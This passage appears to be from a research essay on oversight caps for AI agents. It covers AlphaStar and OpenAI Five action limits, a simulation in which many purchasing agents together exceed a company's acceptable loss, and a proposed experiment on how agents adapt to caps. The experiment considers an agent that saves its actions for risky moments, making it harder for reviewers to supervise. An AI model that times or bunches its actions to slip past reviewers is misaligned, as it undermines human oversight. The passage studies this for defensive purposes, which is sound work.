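A cap could do less damage to an agent's work than it did to AlphaStar's play, because delays often matter less in that work. A StarCraft player who has to wait may lose an army under fire, but a report that arrives ten minutes late is usually just as good, and no opponent exploits the delay. An overseer can therefore often impose a much stricter cap than any StarCraft player could tolerate.

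In Mohammadi's simulation, the limit spared ordinary work and restricted the agents mainly when they all tried to buy at once. With the budget set equal to the loss the company could accept, all the routine purchases before this rush went through, but only 14% of the purchases the agents attempted during it did. This result depends on the simulated demand, which usually used about 85% of the budget. A busier company would have had to turn away routine purchases too.

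Waiting can cause harm in some fields. Vinyals and colleagues name self-driving cars and robotics as fields that, like StarCraft, require decisions in real time, and a car can't wait 20 seconds for permission to brake. Agents that trade shares or defend a network against attack have opponents, so slowness could put them at a disadvantage. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work by itself. A strict cap is easiest to justify for work that is slow by nature and hard to undo, such as signing contracts or deleting records.

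### Limits for groups of agents

When a limit applies to each agent separately, the total allowed for the group rises with the number of agents. OpenAI Five could take up to 450 actions a minute with each hero, or 2,250 across its team of five. Counting each hero separately was reasonable for a contest against five people, but it would understate the work of a single reviewer who had to check all five.

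Copies of the same agent may also act at the same time. OpenAI Five's networks were identical and received nearly the same information, apart from a signal identifying the hero each one controlled, so they could easily respond together to the same event. A group of purchasing agents built on one model could all respond at once to the same price alert.

Mohammadi simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent had its own rate limit and could spend up to $50,000 per order. The company could accept losses of up to $250,000. A price alert then briefly made every agent 100 times as likely to buy. Every order met the rules for individual agents, but the total exceeded the acceptable loss in all 300 runs.

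| Number of agents | Average loss, as a multiple of the acceptable amount |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

Much of the increase arose because the acceptable loss stayed the same as the group grew. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents might well be able to afford larger losses, but a reviewer's capacity doesn't grow when the company adds agents, so the fixed limit is a good model of oversight.

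Real groups of agents can be large. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents from one evaluation. If each agent took three actions a minute and each action took 20 seconds to check, reviewing them all would require about 1,200 reviewers.

An oversight cap should therefore apply to everything that reaches the same reviewer. Reid and colleagues recommend ceilings on the number of agents running at once and on their combined rate of calls. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automatic safeguards that escalate from rate limits on unusually fast agents or parts of a market to a pause on all non-essential activity. Like the safeguard that halted purchases in Mohammadi's simulation, these respond to signs of trouble, so they could be too late to prevent immediate harm. A shared cap applies before such signs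 appear, but one busy agent could use up the allowance and leave none for urgent work elsewhere. Reserving a small part for each agent would reduce that problem.

### An experiment that would test transfer

Researchers could test much of this by training copies of one coding model on the same tasks, some with a cap on tool calls and some without, then evaluating every copy both with and without the cap. Training several copies each way would help separate the effect of the cap from luck.

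| Training | Test | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | No cap | How the agent normally behaves |
| No cap | Cap | What a cap does before the agent adapts to it |
| Cap | Cap | What adaptation changes, compared with the row above |
| Cap | No cap | Whether habits learned under the cap last without it |

To measure timing, the researchers would mark the risky parts of each task in advance, such as moving a database, and compare how often each agent acted before, during and after them. An agent that saves actions for the risky parts should act less often just before them. To measure effect, they would record how many operations each action contained, what it changed, and whether anyone could undo it.

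Reviewers would then look for planted errors, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is a good model for this step. Its participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had obvious faults, and some had silent faults that passed the visible checks. The researchers varied the order between participants so that practice and the difficulty of particular tasks would not distort the comparison.

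The planted errors should have consequences researchers can verify, because people may disagree about whether an action is risky. In Turan's test, even three AI-simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about 125 actions. Researchers shouldn't rely on how confident the reviewers feel, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent faults because they ran generic checks.

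Task success alone isn't enough to judge the agents, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. For the two to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Two versions of the coding agent with similar accuracy might also need different amounts of review.

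Another group of reviewers would watch a recording of the uncapped agent, slowed to the capped agent's pace. They would have as much time per action as the capped agent's reviewers, but would see actions the agent chose without a limit. If they caught more errors than the reviewers of the agent trained under the cap, the way that agent adapted had made it harder to supervise. They could only flag errors, since stopping a recorded agent wouldn't change what it did next.

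The experiment would need more people than most studies of this kind. If reviewers caught 15% of the errors in one group and 30% in another, with one planted error per reviewer, it would need about 120 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those rates are realistic given how few of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command.
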